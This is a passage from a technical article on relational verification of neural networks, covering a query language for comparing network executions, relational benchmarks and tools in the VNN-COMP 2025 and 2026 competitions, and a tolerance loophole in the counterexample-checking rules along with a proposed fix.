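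(assert (and (>= X2[0] -1.0) (<= X2[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X2[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X2[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (> (- Y[0] Y2[0]) 0.15))
```

If no inputs satisfy all the assertions, the property holds. The last line checks only one direction, because swapping the two inputs covers the other.

Besides "equal-to", the language has the keyword "isomorphic-to", which marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network and its compressed version. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to become much more efficient by using these keywords to share bounds between networks. Queries can also refer to hidden neurons, so a user could state a known relation between the copies at a middle layer.

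The language has no quantifiers. A query checks whether some combination of inputs satisfies the assertions, so the language can express k-safety properties for any fixed k. It cannot express generalized noninterference, where a counterexample involves every possible third execution.

### Relational problems in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, included a few relational problems before the new format arrived. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems. Some of its specifications require that the larger of two inputs produce the larger output. Another benchmark, for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, also has monotonicity specifications, but these describe shifts from a fixed point, so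 one varying execution is enough.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in the main track now also comes in version 2.0. Four benchmarks in the secondary track exist only in that version. Judging by their names, two of these are relational, with monotonic_acasxu_2026 comparing two executions of one collision-avoidance network and isomorphic_acasxu_2026 comparing networks with different weights. Each has 50 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Together they make up less than 3% of the competition's 3,618 problems. They were in the secondary track because fewer than half of the participants voted for them.

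Six of the 13 tools are listed as entered in both benchmarks, including the competition winner, α,β-CROWN. The PyRAT team, which came third, reports using zonotopes designed for relations between inputs and networks. Most of the other tools were either entered only in main-track benchmarks or listed with a selection that omits these two. None of the specialised relational verifiers in the table above were entered in 2025 or 2026, so the competition results cannot show how they compare with one another or with general tools.

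Under the 2026 rules for checking counterexamples, a tool could earn full points on some relational properties by submitting the same input twice. The organisers run the network on the submitted inputs, which must satisfy the specification exactly. If the outputs miss the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, although the result does not count against tools that claim a proof. Suppose a monotonicity query asks for a pair with f(x) > f(x′) and allows x = x′. Two identical inputs give a difference of exactly 0, which is within the tolerance, so by the letter of the rule the pair would earn full points even if the network is monotonic. Requiring f(x) to exceed f(x′) by clearly more than 0.0001 avoids the problem.
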